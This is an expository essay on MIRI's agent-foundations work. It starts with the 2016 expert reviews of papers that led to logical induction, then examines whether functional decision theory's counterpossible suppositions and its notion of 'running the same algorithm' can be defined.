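In 2016, the Open Philanthropy Project was considering a grant to MIRI and asked twelve anonymous reviewers, four of its own technical advisers and eight outside experts, to assess recent MIRI papers. Soares (2016) published replies in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, which covers three papers. *Logical Induction* is not among them, but two were its precursors. *Inductive Coherence* gave a method for making probabilities respect logical relations, such as two claims excluding each other. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* gave a method for learning how often claims of some kind are true. The third paper was about a theorem prover that reasons about its own logic.

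One outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* was enthusiastic about the area but "unexcited by the particular problems" MIRI had chosen. Soares replied that MIRI deliberately looks for questions that do not suit the established methods of computer science, because other people will work on the rest. An adviser expected advanced AI systems to reason by heuristics, with logic as one tool among others, and doubted that problems about self-referential proofs would affect them. Soares answered that a heuristic will probably not work well if it approximates a method that does not work. This is a reason to look for a sound ideal method, but it does not show that heuristics in real systems will approximate it.

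An adviser raised another objection, which also applies to logical induction. *Inductive Coherence* guarantees good probabilities eventually, but an actual system has fixed computing power. A system could meet the guarantee and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as more computing would correct it. The adviser wanted to know whether a system with fixed computing power behaves reasonably. Soares agreed that this was a good research subject but thought the machine-learning community would pursue it without MIRI's help.

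The same adviser corrected Soares's claim that the axioms of probability force every provable or refutable statement to have probability 1 or 0. The axioms do this only if the probabilities respect the logical relations between statements. Soares conceded the point, saying that one can treat "φ" and "not φ" as unrelated labels and give them any probabilities, but that such probabilities don't help in reasoning about φ.

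An outside reviewer asked for natural examples in which the algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier methods do not, and Soares agreed that the lack of them was a weakness. His example was PA, which has infinitely many axioms. If a method gives each axiom an independent probability of 1/2, the first ten have a joint probability of 1/1,024, and all of them together have probability 0. Such a method can never learn that the axioms of PA hold. Garrabrant and colleagues later proved that logical inductors avoid this problem because they give positive probability to any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. Their paper also has many more examples, so it answers the reviewer's objection better than the precursor could.

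The same reviewer complained that an algorithm that goes through all proofs takes exponential time. Soares replied that he was not looking for practical algorithms. The existing ideal methods of prediction are uncomputable, so to him "doubly exponential" mainly means "computable", which is progress. Whether this reply is convincing depends on whether the goal is to define good reasoning or to write a program that can be run.

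The paper on unbounded delays did worse. One outside reviewer found gaps in the proof of its main theorem, though he suspected they could be repaired, and Soares's colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. Another wrote that its conclusions added very little to what was already known, and Soares agreed with nearly all of that review. Before seeing any reviews, he had given outside reviewers only an 8% chance of rating the paper "good", against 20% for *Inductive Coherence*. He thought neither paper was compelling alone, but defended both because the simplest method for respecting logical relations and the simplest method for learning frequencies had seemed incompatible, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction. The reviews are therefore fair evidence of how experts saw MIRI's choice of problems in 2016, but they do not assess logical induction, the result that Soares thought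 justified the choice.

### If the program had returned something else

In another exchange, about decision theory, an adviser thought that an account of counterfactual reasoning would help with logical uncertainty, but not the other way round. Soares disagreed. Suppose two copies of a deterministic program play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each should reason that if it cooperates, the other will too, and that if it defects, the other will defect. But the program can do only one of these things, so one of the suppositions is logically impossible. To compare them, he argued, the program needs probabilities for both "the function I compute returns cooperate" and "the function I compute returns defect".

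A logical inductor can give the agent a probability for each output until the deductive process settles what the program returns. The agent also needs to know what would follow from each output, including those that are impossible. People can often answer such questions. A mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false may reply that there would be elliptic curves of a kind that the theorem's proof rules out, and not that anything follows from a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues include this ability among their seventeen properties, but describe their algorithm's case only as "interesting but unclear".

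The theorem about conditional probabilities in "Logical Induction" covers only assumptions that are consistent with the axioms. If PA proves that an agent returns ONE in Newcomb's problem, the price of "the agent returns TWO" tends to $0, so the conditional probability becomes zero divided by zero in the limit. Using implications instead also fails, because traders buy spurious ones, such as "if the agent returns TWO, it gets $5,000,000", until their prices approach $1.

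## Whether functional decision theory's central supposition is defined

FDT needs an account of what would follow if a program returned an output that it provably never returns, a question that logical inductors leave open. A deterministic function that returns "one box" on some input does so by mathematical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. When a follower of FDT asks what would happen if her function returned "two boxes" instead, she is considering a counterpossible, a conditional whose first half is impossible. The philosophers' main objection to FDT is that nobody has defined how to suppose such a thing. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

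### Setting the output of one's own function

The operator that Yudkowsky and Soares first wanted for supposing a mathematical sentence, called `true`, would tell the agent, for example, how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. She could then evaluate each action a by supposing that "my function returns a" is true. But "it's not clear how to define" the operator, they write, so they give the agent a graph instead. Their equation is:

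FDT(P, G, x) = the action a with the highest value of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

- P is the agent's probability distribution over a set of variables. Some of these stand for physical facts, such as whether the opaque box is full. Others stand for mathematical facts, such as the value of 6288 + 1048 or the output of her own function.
- G is a graph whose arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it.
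- x is what she has observed.
- V is her utility, and E is its expected value.
- do is an operator that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for reasoning about causes. It sets one variable to a chosen value, recomputes everything that the arrows lead to from there, and leaves the other variables as they were.

On the left of the equation, FDT(P, G, x) is the action the agent takes. Inside the do operator, it is a variable in her model, which she can refer to without knowing its value. The circularity is harmless for the same reason that a program can contain its own code.

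CDT uses the same operator on a different variable. In a CDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, her predisposition has arrows to both her act and the prediction. She sets the act, and since no arrow leads from the act to the box, the probability that the box is full stays the same. In FDT's graph, the output of the agent's function replaces the predisposition, and the agent sets that output. This changes both the act and the prediction, so the box is full with probability 0.99 if the function returns "one box" and 0.01 if it returns "two boxes".

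The two theories also treat observations differently. CDT conditions the agent's probabilities on what she has seen, whereas in FDT an observation only determines which variable she sets. If she sees y instead of x, she sets her function's output on input y.

Anyone who has P, G and x can apply FDT's equation as mechanically as CDT's, but FDT has no method for finding the graph G. Pearl has explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but no one has done the same for arrows that start from mathematical variables. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory", and are not sure that Pearl's framework allows a satisfactory solution.

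Newcomb's problem shows why statistics alone would not be enough. The two graphs have the same shape and differ only in whether they label the common source of the act and the prediction a mathematical function or a physical trait, so no record of earlier players could show which label is correct. Yet the agent's choice depends on whether she may suppose that source to be different.

### Supposing a falsehood of mathematics

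In his referee report, *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz wrote that he knew of no good models for supposing impossible propositions. The obvious model is proof by contradiction, in which a mathematician accepts whatever she can derive from the supposition. To prove that there is no largest prime, she supposes that there is one, multiplies all the primes together and adds 1. None of the primes divides the result, so she accepts that if there were a largest prime, there would be a larger one.

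But everything follows from a contradiction. If counterpossibles work this way, supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains $1,000,000, so FDT could not sensibly compare one-boxing with two-boxing.

The usual philosophical analysis of counterfactuals, due to Stalnaker and Lewis, has much the same result. On that analysis, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the most similar possible worlds where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional counts as true whatever B is. Some philosophers therefore add impossible worlds, where a mathematical falsehood can be true without everything else being true. Yudkowsky and Soares refer readers to work on counterpossibles but do not adopt a particular account.

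Adding impossible worlds leaves the problem of deciding which of them is most similar to ours. MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. He concludes that, because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, they would be radically different there, and the world would have no atoms or electrons and nothing of value. An agent who evaluated alternatives this way would always approve of whatever her function already returns, since any other output would imply a world with nothing of value.

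Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about "the twin prime conjecture is false", although either that sentence or its negation is probably a contradiction. A follower of FDT also needs only to answer questions such as how a predictor's prediction would change if her function returned something else, not to have a theory of every counterpossible, and people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them.

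The twin primes example is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, so mathematicians can treat its falsehood as a possibility they have not ruled out. Fermat's last theorem is a better example because it has been proved, yet people can still sensibly discuss what would follow if it were false. This supports the claim that useful heuristics exist, but by agent-foundations researchers' own standard, relying on a heuristic that people cannot spell out does not count as understanding.

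### A supposition that is merely false

Schwarz wonders why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". That may be false, but not mathematically false, because there could be agents who choose A.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They rejected it because the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the function she actually uses. For the prediction to match her choice, she would have to imagine predictors of that function predicting as if it behaved differently, which reintroduces the counterpossible.

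Schwarz's version seems to avoid this, at least in Newcomb's problem. It requires supposing only that the agent had a different character, which is possible. Because the predictor studied her, the predictor would have noticed the difference and made a different prediction.

Supposing that the agent had a different character works less well in another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, where an agent and her psychological twin play the Prisoner's Dilemma in separate rooms. If the agent had been the kind who cooperates, her twin's character would have been the same, so she would still do better by defecting. Real twins might share an upbringing that shaped both of them, but Yudkowsky and Soares also have in mind two species that arrive at the same decision theory with no such common cause. Cases like this may be why they insist on a mathematical supposition. Schwarz guessed that they had a reason,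 though he did not find one in their paper.

### Whether Joyce's theorem covers FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's representation theorem applies to FDT as well as to CDT. Joyce left open how an agent should suppose that she performs an act, and they say that FDT differs from CDT only on this point. If they are right, FDT already has the axiomatic foundation that philosophers ask for. Schwarz objects that FDT's supposition violates two of the theorem's conditions, listed earlier as coherence and certainty.

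To be coherent, the probabilities under a supposition must obey the laws of probability. Schwarz assumes that an agent who supposes that her function returns "two boxes" remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, since otherwise she might be unsure whether 0 = 1. But those axioms imply that her function returns "one box". She is then certain of both the axioms and something they refute, which the laws of probability forbid.

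Treating the function's output as a variable in a graph removes this conflict. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, P need not connect that variable to the axioms of arithmetic. They also do not require certainty about sums, and say only that the variable for 6288 + 1048 will "hopefully" have most of its probability on 7336. When the agent sets her function's output, she gets a new distribution over the values of the variables, and its probabilities add up to 1.

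The drawback of this model is that the laws of probability no longer rule out mathematical contradictions. Let F be the output of the agent's function, and let C be the output of an identical copy that the predictor runs. If the graph has an arrow from F to C, then setting F to "two boxes" also sets C to "two boxes", and FDT recommends taking one box. If the arrow is missing, C still returns "one box" when F returns "two boxes", so the same function gives two different answers to the same question. The distribution is still coherent, but the contents of the box no longer vary with F, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. The arrows therefore have to contain all the mathematical knowledge that coherence would normally require.

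Certainty requires that whatever an agent supposes is certain under that supposition. Schwarz tests this with a case in which Stormy can ruin Donald by revealing an indiscretion and is very good at predicting how he would respond to blackmail. FDT tells Donald to refuse to pay, because if his function returned "refuse", Stormy would probably not have blackmailed him. But then he would have had no demand to refuse. So if supposing an act means supposing that FDT returns it, then on the supposition that Donald refuses, he probably does not refuse, which violates Certainty.

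Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to drop their claims about what would happen if the agent performed an act, and to say instead that she supposes only that FDT returns that act. Certainty then holds automatically, because the do operator sets the variable to the value supposed. Joyce's third condition, regularity, also holds, because the operator never lowers the probability of cases in which the variable already had that value. An agent who ranks the possible outputs of her function, rather than her acts, could therefore satisfy all three conditions on supposition.

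Regularity also limits which beliefs an FDT agent can start from. Suppose Donald has received the demand and is certain that he is being blackmailed, and is 90% sure that his function returns "refuse". Since the probability that both are true is 0.9, regularity requires that the probability of blackmail, on the supposition that his function returns "refuse", is at least 0.9. But FDT's reason for refusing is that this probability is low. FDT can therefore satisfy regularity only if P contains the beliefs Donald had before the demand arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares's equation does use those earlier beliefs, since it does not condition on x.

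The theorem might therefore cover a version of FDT, but only one that represents how Donald ranked his function's outputs before he knew about the demand. This would not satisfy Schwarz, who thinks that someone already being blackmailed should of course make a single $1 payment to escape ruin. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue only by analogy with CDT, without checking each of the theorem's conditions. Even a complete proof would not determine where the arrows go, because Joyce's axioms leave that judgment to the agent.

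### What stays the same

Schwarz also asks what the agent should hold fixed. Suppose FDT returns B in one problem and B′ in another. When the agent considers the supposition that FDT returns A in the first problem, should it hold fixed that FDT returns B′ in the second? If not, FDT may recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

In the graph, each input to the function has its own variable, and do sets only one of them, so the function's outputs on other inputs stay the same unless an arrow connects them. This default can be too strict. Suppose the agent in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma sees red walls and her twin sees blue ones. Their inputs differ, so there are two variables. Without an arrow between them, supposing that she cooperates has no effect on what her twin does, and FDT recommends defecting. Someone has to connect the variables for inputs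 that differ only in wall colour, without also connecting unrelated decisions.

The philosopher Ben Levinstein and Soares discuss this kind of dependence in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). They require that if one copy of a function were to return *a* on some input, every other copy would return *a* on the same input. This covers a perfect copy in identical circumstances. They also want the outputs of a function and a decent approximation of it to vary together, but they don't define how similar the two functions must be.

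### Verdicts without a definition

Levinstein and Soares concede that "there is as yet no full theory of counterlogicals or functional similarity", where counterlogicals are counterpossibles about logic and mathematics. They conclude that FDT will remain "underspecified in important respects" until someone supplies an account of reasoning about such claims or reformulates the theory to avoid them. They mean that FDT lacks a definition, but they think it still gives verdicts in the cases they consider, because in each one it is clear what depends on the agent's function.

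"Cheating Death in Damascus" takes its title from a case in which Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death, who is never wrong, has already predicted where she will be, and she dies if they are in the same city. She values her life at $1,000. A CDT agent who expects to stay concludes that fleeing would save her, and one who expects to flee concludes that staying would. On Joyce's version of CDT, she ends up 50.05% confident that she will stay, where the two options have equal expected utility. She may then pay $1 to flee, though she is sure to die either way. In the graph for FDT, arrows run from the function's output to both her location and Death's. An FDT agent dies whatever the function returns, so she stays and keeps the dollar.

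Levinstein and Soares say that Death does not need to run a copy of the agent for this to work. He might have an appointment book that lists where she will be. They hold that if she thinks the book is reliable, its contents depend on her function. They reach a different conclusion about a predictor who goes by eye colour. Even if 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, a blue-eyed follower of FDT will not think the prediction depends on her function, so she will take both boxes too.

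A definition would have to specify how the book differs from the eye colour, though most readers can probably see a difference. Levinstein and Soares suggest that the difference can partly be identified from the agent's conditional probabilities. If the predictor looks only at eye colour, then once the agent knows that her eyes are blue, learning her choice gives her no further information about the prediction. With the appointment book, even if she knows a great deal about herself, she can still learn what is in the book from her choice, unless she already knows enough to predict that choice. This is a useful test for arrows, but by itself it cannot distinguish FDT's graph for Newcomb's problem from CDT's, because both contain the same pattern of probabilities.

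Another of their cases comes from Joyce, and its verdict depends on details that they had to add. An agent has a gun aimed at a despot. In her population, 20% of people have a brain lesion that makes them bold but gives them shaky hands. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. A miss is worth −30, a hit 10 and not shooting 0. CDT's graph has an arrow from the lesion to the act. FDT's graph cannot have an arrow from the lesion to the function's output, because no lesion can change what a mathematical function returns on a given input.

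Levinstein and Soares therefore call the case underspecified for FDT, meaning that its description does not say how the lesion and the function jointly produce the act. In the version they supply, each person has a built-in algorithm that sometimes overrides FDT and otherwise follows its advice, and the lesion does not affect how often the algorithm overrides FDT. When FDT is in control, the chance of a lesion is 0.2, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and FDT recommends it. By the rates in the original case, two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so shooters average about −16.7. Levinstein and Soares attribute this to factors that a decision theory cannot control, but they also admit that the correct answer can change if the details are filled in differently.

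### Whether CDT has the same problem

MacAskill draws a harsher conclusion from the missing definition, calling FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". Demski replied that he understood FDT as an umbrella term for the decision theories developed around MIRI, so its vagueness was partly deliberate. He considers UDT a more concrete statement of what matters. This is a reasonable account of the paper's purpose, but Yudkowsky and Soares also present FDT as a rival that outperforms CDT and EDT, and a family of possible theories cannot do that until one of them is specified.

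Demski's stronger reply, which he credits to Yudkowsky, is that CDT also takes the structure of a problem as given. CDT's equation contains a graph too, and includes no method for drawing it. He grants that finding causal arrows may seem easier, but describes a case where it might not be. A robot that repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact simulation of itself may find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than to work out that the two run on separate computers and have no causal influence on each other.

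The two equations are parallel in form, but FDT's has weaker support. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it "rests on shakier philosophical foundations" than CDT's, because only the causal arrows have an account like Pearl's. Researchers can often test a causal arrow by experiment, but they can't test an arrow from a mathematical function this way, because nobody can make the function return a different output.

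Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT also needs impossible suppositions, because a follower of CDT imagines her body acting differently while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this. He says that a causal decision theorist who supposes that she takes one box imagines that her decision function returned "one box", and that Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms certainly do not appeal to impossible scenarios. His reply works if "her decision function" means whatever function she happens to be using, because she could have been using a different one. If it means one particular mathematical function, the scenario he describes is as impossible as FDT's. So causal decision theorists can avoid impossible suppositions by treating it as contingent which function the agent uses. Demski thinks this only postpones the problem. He argues that if physics is ultimately mathematics, then a supposition about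 a physical event is ultimately a supposition about mathematics, though he does not expect causal decision theorists to agree readily.

Demski also admits that specifying these counterfactuals is a grave difficulty, one that would seem damning to him if some other approach could avoid it. He regards logical induction as substantial progress on the objection about coherence, but so far researchers have got only a form of conditional probability out of it. The resulting theory is closer in spirit to EDT and matches FDT in some problems but not in general. He also points to a toy model written in provability logic, in which a deterministic agent considers several outputs based on what it can prove. The model is clearly defined, but it does not use FDT's graphs, so he finds it a little awkward to call it an example of FDT.

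For an agent who is unsure which graph is right, Levinstein and Soares give a general formula that calculates expected utility on each possible graph and weights the results by her credence in that graph. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem has credence q that the prediction depends on her function. If it does, taking one box is worth $979,000 more than taking both. If it does not, taking one box is worth $1,000 less. She should therefore take one box if q is more than about 0.001, or more than 0.05 if the predictor is right only 51% of the time. So the agent may be able to choose without being sure where the arrows go, but "the prediction depends on my function" must still be the sort of claim that can be true or false.

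### Similar algorithms and the return of EDT

In June 2026, a philosophy blogger argued in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that the central supposition of functional decision theory (FDT) is undefined. The predictor in Newcomb's problem presumably runs an algorithm similar to the agent's, not an exact copy. The blogger argues that there is no fact about what one function would return in an impossible world where a different function returned something other than what it actually returns. On this view, FDT gives no verdict even in the problem meant to motivate it, unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

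The blogger then considers replacing the impossible supposition with an ordinary one. The agent would compare how much money she would expect to have if she learned that her algorithm takes one box with how much she would expect if she learned that it takes both. This has a clear meaning, but it turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT. Suppose that a gene makes people likely to take both boxes, and the predictor looks only for the gene. Learning that her algorithm takes one box would be evidence that she lacks the gene, so she would take one box, although FDT is supposed to recommend two. For the same reason, she would choose not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as an argument against EDT.

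Another repair would count only what the agent learns about other algorithms, which excludes the lesion because it is not an algorithm. The blogger answers with a case in which an algorithm checks whether a person has the lesion and, if so, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. The agent would again abstain, because not smoking is evidence about what that algorithm did. The blogger concludes that FDT needs a measure of how one algorithm bears on another that does not reduce to correlation, and doubts that one exists.

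This objection is more precise than Schwarz's and agrees with what FDT's defenders say about their own attempts. Demski's evidence that logical induction leads to something like EDT also supports it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a version of FDT that conditions on mathematical facts, but they call it evidential and say no one has a definition of conditional probability that works for false mathematical sentences.

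The blogger's claim that FDT's verdict can never be derived is too strong. A footnote in the essay makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs always match, and Levinstein and Soares's rule gives a verdict for exact copies with the same input. One reader, who accepts FDT-like theories, replied that critics should also recognize the interesting ideas in a theory they cannot accept as it stands, and should not call it empty.

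A defender of FDT could try to use deduction for cases between exact copies and mere correlations. If the twin in the red room can prove that her function never uses the colour of the walls, she can suppose that it returns "cooperate" for her and deduce, without relying on any correlation, that it does the same for her twin in the blue room. But this method covers only connections that she can prove, and it makes her a proof-searching agent, which can also deduce absurd consequences from supposing outputs that it never returns.

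### What would settle it

FDT's defenders could answer the charge with a procedure that takes a description of a decision problem, without any arrows from mathematical variables, and returns the graph. In the disputed cases, the graph should imply that when the agent's output changes, the output of her twin in the blue room changes too, while her eye colour, genes and lesions, and her function's choices in unrelated problems, stay the same. For a predictor who runs a rough approximation of her, the procedure should determine whether the prediction changes, or how probable a change is. If the procedure works from conditional probabilities, its inventor would have to show that it does not give EDT's answer when an algorithm checks for the lesion.

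Critics could show that no procedure can do all of this. The 2026 essay does not prove it, since it only rejects several candidates and then asks what else there could be. Defenders could also stop looking for a single correct graph. Demski suggests that counterpossibles might be subjective, as prior probabilities are for many Bayesians, though he grants that less indeterminacy is better. FDT would then be as well defined as other theories that take an agent's judgments as inputs. But if a follower of FDT left out the arrow from her function to the prediction and took both boxes, there would be no basis for saying she had made a mistake.

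## When two systems count as running the same algorithm

Other systems that compute the same function as an FDT agent are the clearest candidates for things that are supposed to vary with its output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and illustrate it with two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, which may differ in design but will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. If both happen to be pink, their colours are not dependent in this way, since replacing the one in Paris with a green one would leave the one in Tokyo pink. Yudkowsky and Soares require only that Newcomb's predictor have an accurate model of the agent's decision function, which acts as a "twin" in her mind, and she need not be a copy of the agent. They take no position on what computations are, but MacAskill argues that FDT needs one.

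### Two calculators and a minus sign

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. For 2 + 3 they display 5 and −5, and for 3 − 5 they display −2 and 2. If the minus sign has its usual meaning on the foreign calculator, that calculator computes the answer and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If the sign instead marks positive numbers there and its absence marks negative ones, the two run the same algorithm in different notations. MacAskill thinks the calculators are just two physical processes, and that there is no fact about which algorithm either runs until someone interprets its inputs and outputs.

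He concludes that FDT gives no determinate verdict even if the predictor simulates the agent. On one interpretation of its output, the simulation ran the agent's algorithm, so under FDT she should take one box, but on another it ran a different algorithm, so she should take both.

A reader replied that the two calculators are "clearly isomorphic", because a one-to-one translation turns each display into the other. In the same way, an agent's "one box" corresponds to a French simulation's "une boîte". The reader said this translation is the one relevant to the problem, but did not explain why.

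The way the predictor uses the simulation's output can explain why the agent should take one box on either interpretation of that output. Suppose the predictor fills the box if the simulation prints 1. If 1 means "one box", the simulation computes the agent's function, so supposing that the function returns "one box" implies that the simulation prints 1 and the box is full. If 1 means "two boxes", the simulation computes the opposite function. Supposing that the agent's function returns "one box" then implies that the opposite function returns "two boxes", so the simulation still prints 1 and the box is still full.

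The calculators are therefore a good objection to the definition as worded, which mentions only systems that compute the same function, but not to a version that also includes functions whose outputs can be deduced from the agent's. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a defence from August 2025, keeps the original wording. Its example is a person who predicts that a calculator will answer 76 to 34 + 42, so that the person and the calculator both depend on the addition function. But someone who correctly predicts that the foreign calculator will display −76 must also add.

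### Whether a rock computes

MacAskill's broader worry is that most accounts of physical computation let one process run very many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, supposing that the algorithm had a different output would mean supposing a different economy, even though the economy has nothing to do with her choice.

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument of this kind in 1988, and Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof. A finite automaton has a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows each one. Putnam's example alternates between states A and B. He considers an object such as a rock from 12:00 to 12:07, and assumes that it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let s₁ to s₇ be the ranges of physical states it passes through in the seven successive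 minutes. Let a mean "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and b mean "s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary object implements all of them. Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the right structure.

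Chalmers objects that an automaton's rule covers what would happen under other conditions as well as what did happen. If the rock's surroundings had been slightly different, it might have gone from a to some state that is neither a nor b. And if the automaton also has states C and D that it never enters on this run, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Putnam has matched only a trace, the record of a single run. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. But a trace is not enough for FDT. A simulation is useful to a predictor because its output would have been different for a different agent. The rock would have gone through the same seven states whatever the agent was like, and only our labels for them would have differed.

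Chalmers then shows that his own requirement is too easy to meet. Suppose an object contains a clock, a part that reliably steps through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays in whatever position someone sets. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and each dial position provides a separate run that can include states the actual run misses. Any object with both therefore implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers responds by tying implementation to a different class of automata, and argues that implementing one of these strongly constrains the physical system. Shagrir argues in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that a system can still implement several automata at once on this account.

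*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a forum post, makes a simpler objection. By Putnam's method, the list 1, 2, 3, … also implements any program, since one can match step N with the number N. Such a mapping only lists the steps of the computation, so whoever writes it down has to work them out some other way. A predictor would therefore need to know the agent's choice before she could label a rock's states to match the agent's computation.

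Searle thought a tighter definition could avoid implying that walls run WordStar, but would not address the underlying problem that a physical state is computational only relative to someone who assigns it that role. MacAskill makes a similar claim about the calculators. Recent philosophers make a more limited claim. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, describe systems that potentially compute several functions, with no fact about which one they actually compute. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, distinguish uncertainty about how to group physical states into abstract ones from uncertainty about how to interpret the abstract states.

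Electronic gates can illustrate uncertainty about how to interpret a system's physical states and about how to group them. Suppose a gate gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high means "true", the gate computes "and". If high means "false", it computes "or". Now suppose another gate gives a high voltage when both inputs are high, a low voltage when both are low, and a medium voltage otherwise. If high means "true" and we group medium with low, it computes "and". If we group medium with high, it computes "or".

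A system's purpose may determine which computation it performs. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir argues that what a system's states are about helps determine which mathematical function it computes. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that the methods scientists use to confirm physical hypotheses can also single out one computational description. Decision theory adds a constraint, because the outputs that matter are actions. If the three-level gate controls an arm that takes the second box at a medium or high voltage but not at a low one, then medium and high count as the same output.

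### Same text, same steps, same function

Computer scientists have more precise ways to compare programs, because the meaning of a programming language is fixed in advance. Consider three programs that add up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

- Loop starts from 0 and adds 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n. For n = 4, its running totals are 1, 3, 6 and 10.
- Renamed loop is the same except that the programmer has given the variables different names.
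- Formula calculates n × (n + 1) / 2. For n = 4, it multiplies 4 by 5 and halves the result to get 10.

Loop and Renamed loop have different texts but go through the same steps. Loop and Formula go through different steps but compute the same input-output function. A computer can compare two texts character by character, but whether two programs go through the same steps depends on what counts as a step, which a programmer can define in more or less detail.

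Denotational semantics, a branch of program semantics, takes the meaning of a program to be the function it computes. For example, a program might define sum(0) as 0 and sum(n) as n + sum(n − 1). A first reading of the definition establishes only that sum(0) is 0. A second reading uses that result to give sum(1) = 1, and a third gives sum(2) = 3. The program's meaning is the complete function that these partial results approach, and the formula n(n + 1)/2 has the same meaning for whole numbers. A commenter on Casper's *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory* (2020) proposed viewing agents this way. On this view, an agent determines how its code behaves, though it does not choose the code, and predictions depend on that behaviour.

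Sameness of function seems the best match for what Yudkowsky and Soares want, since their calculators may differ in design. But no general procedure can test for it. Given the agent's program F and any other program M, we can write a program G that first runs M and, if M ever stops, does whatever F does. G computes the same function as F if M stops, and never returns anything if M runs forever. So a test that could compare any two programs would determine whether M stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every M. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to every question about a program's input-output function, except those that have the same answer for all programs.

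Some particular cases can still be settled. A short proof by induction shows that Loop and Formula agree for every n. Running two programs also shows whether they agree on a single input, if they are known to stop. But agreement on one input is too weak a standard for running the same algorithm. A program that always prints "one box" agrees with an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem, but it would have printed the same thing if the agent had been a two-boxer.

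### Cooperating without a verdict on sameness

Programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by reading each other's code show that an agent may not need to know whether another system is the same as itself. Howard and McAfee's program does need to know, because it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which is the strictest standard of sameness. If it instead cooperated with any program that computes the same function, Rice's theorem implies that it could not always determine whether its opponent qualified.

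FairBot cooperates when it can prove that its opponent cooperates, whether or not the two are the same. It cooperates with PrudentBot, though the two compute different functions, since FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. Rice's theorem does not rule out a FairBot with a limit on the length of proofs, because it can defect whenever it finds no proof. As a result, it defects against some opponents that would have cooperated. For example, suppose an opponent cooperates unless PA proves a contradiction. If PA is consistent, the opponent cooperates, but PA cannot prove its own consistency, so FairBot defects.

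An FDT agent could instead deduce what follows from each of her possible outputs, despite the risk of spurious proofs. She would not need to decide whether two systems run the same algorithm either. She could handle the foreign notation by proving that one output is always the reverse of the other.

### Verdicts that jump

MacAskill's other objection is that FDT's advice can change abruptly. Suppose a physical process S, like the lesion in the smoking case, makes people tend to take one box and also puts money in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes, because the correlation is merely statistical. Now suppose another agent inspects S, sees that it will make the chooser a one-boxer, and puts in the money for that reason. MacAskill expects a follower of FDT to take one box here, and asks why the agent's involvement should matter so much. If one gradually made that agent less sophisticated,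 or made S more like a predictor, at some point a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's advice.

A commenter who works at MIRI doubted that the detour changes anything. In the simplest graph he could draw, S still comes before the decision, so FDT would not treat S as depending on the agent's function. He also pointed out that decisions are often discontinuous. Someone who always picks the cheaper of two hotels will switch if a small price change makes the other one cheaper. Demski made the same point about expected utility in general, and added that CDT's recommendation can also reverse when a small change affects which causal structure applies.

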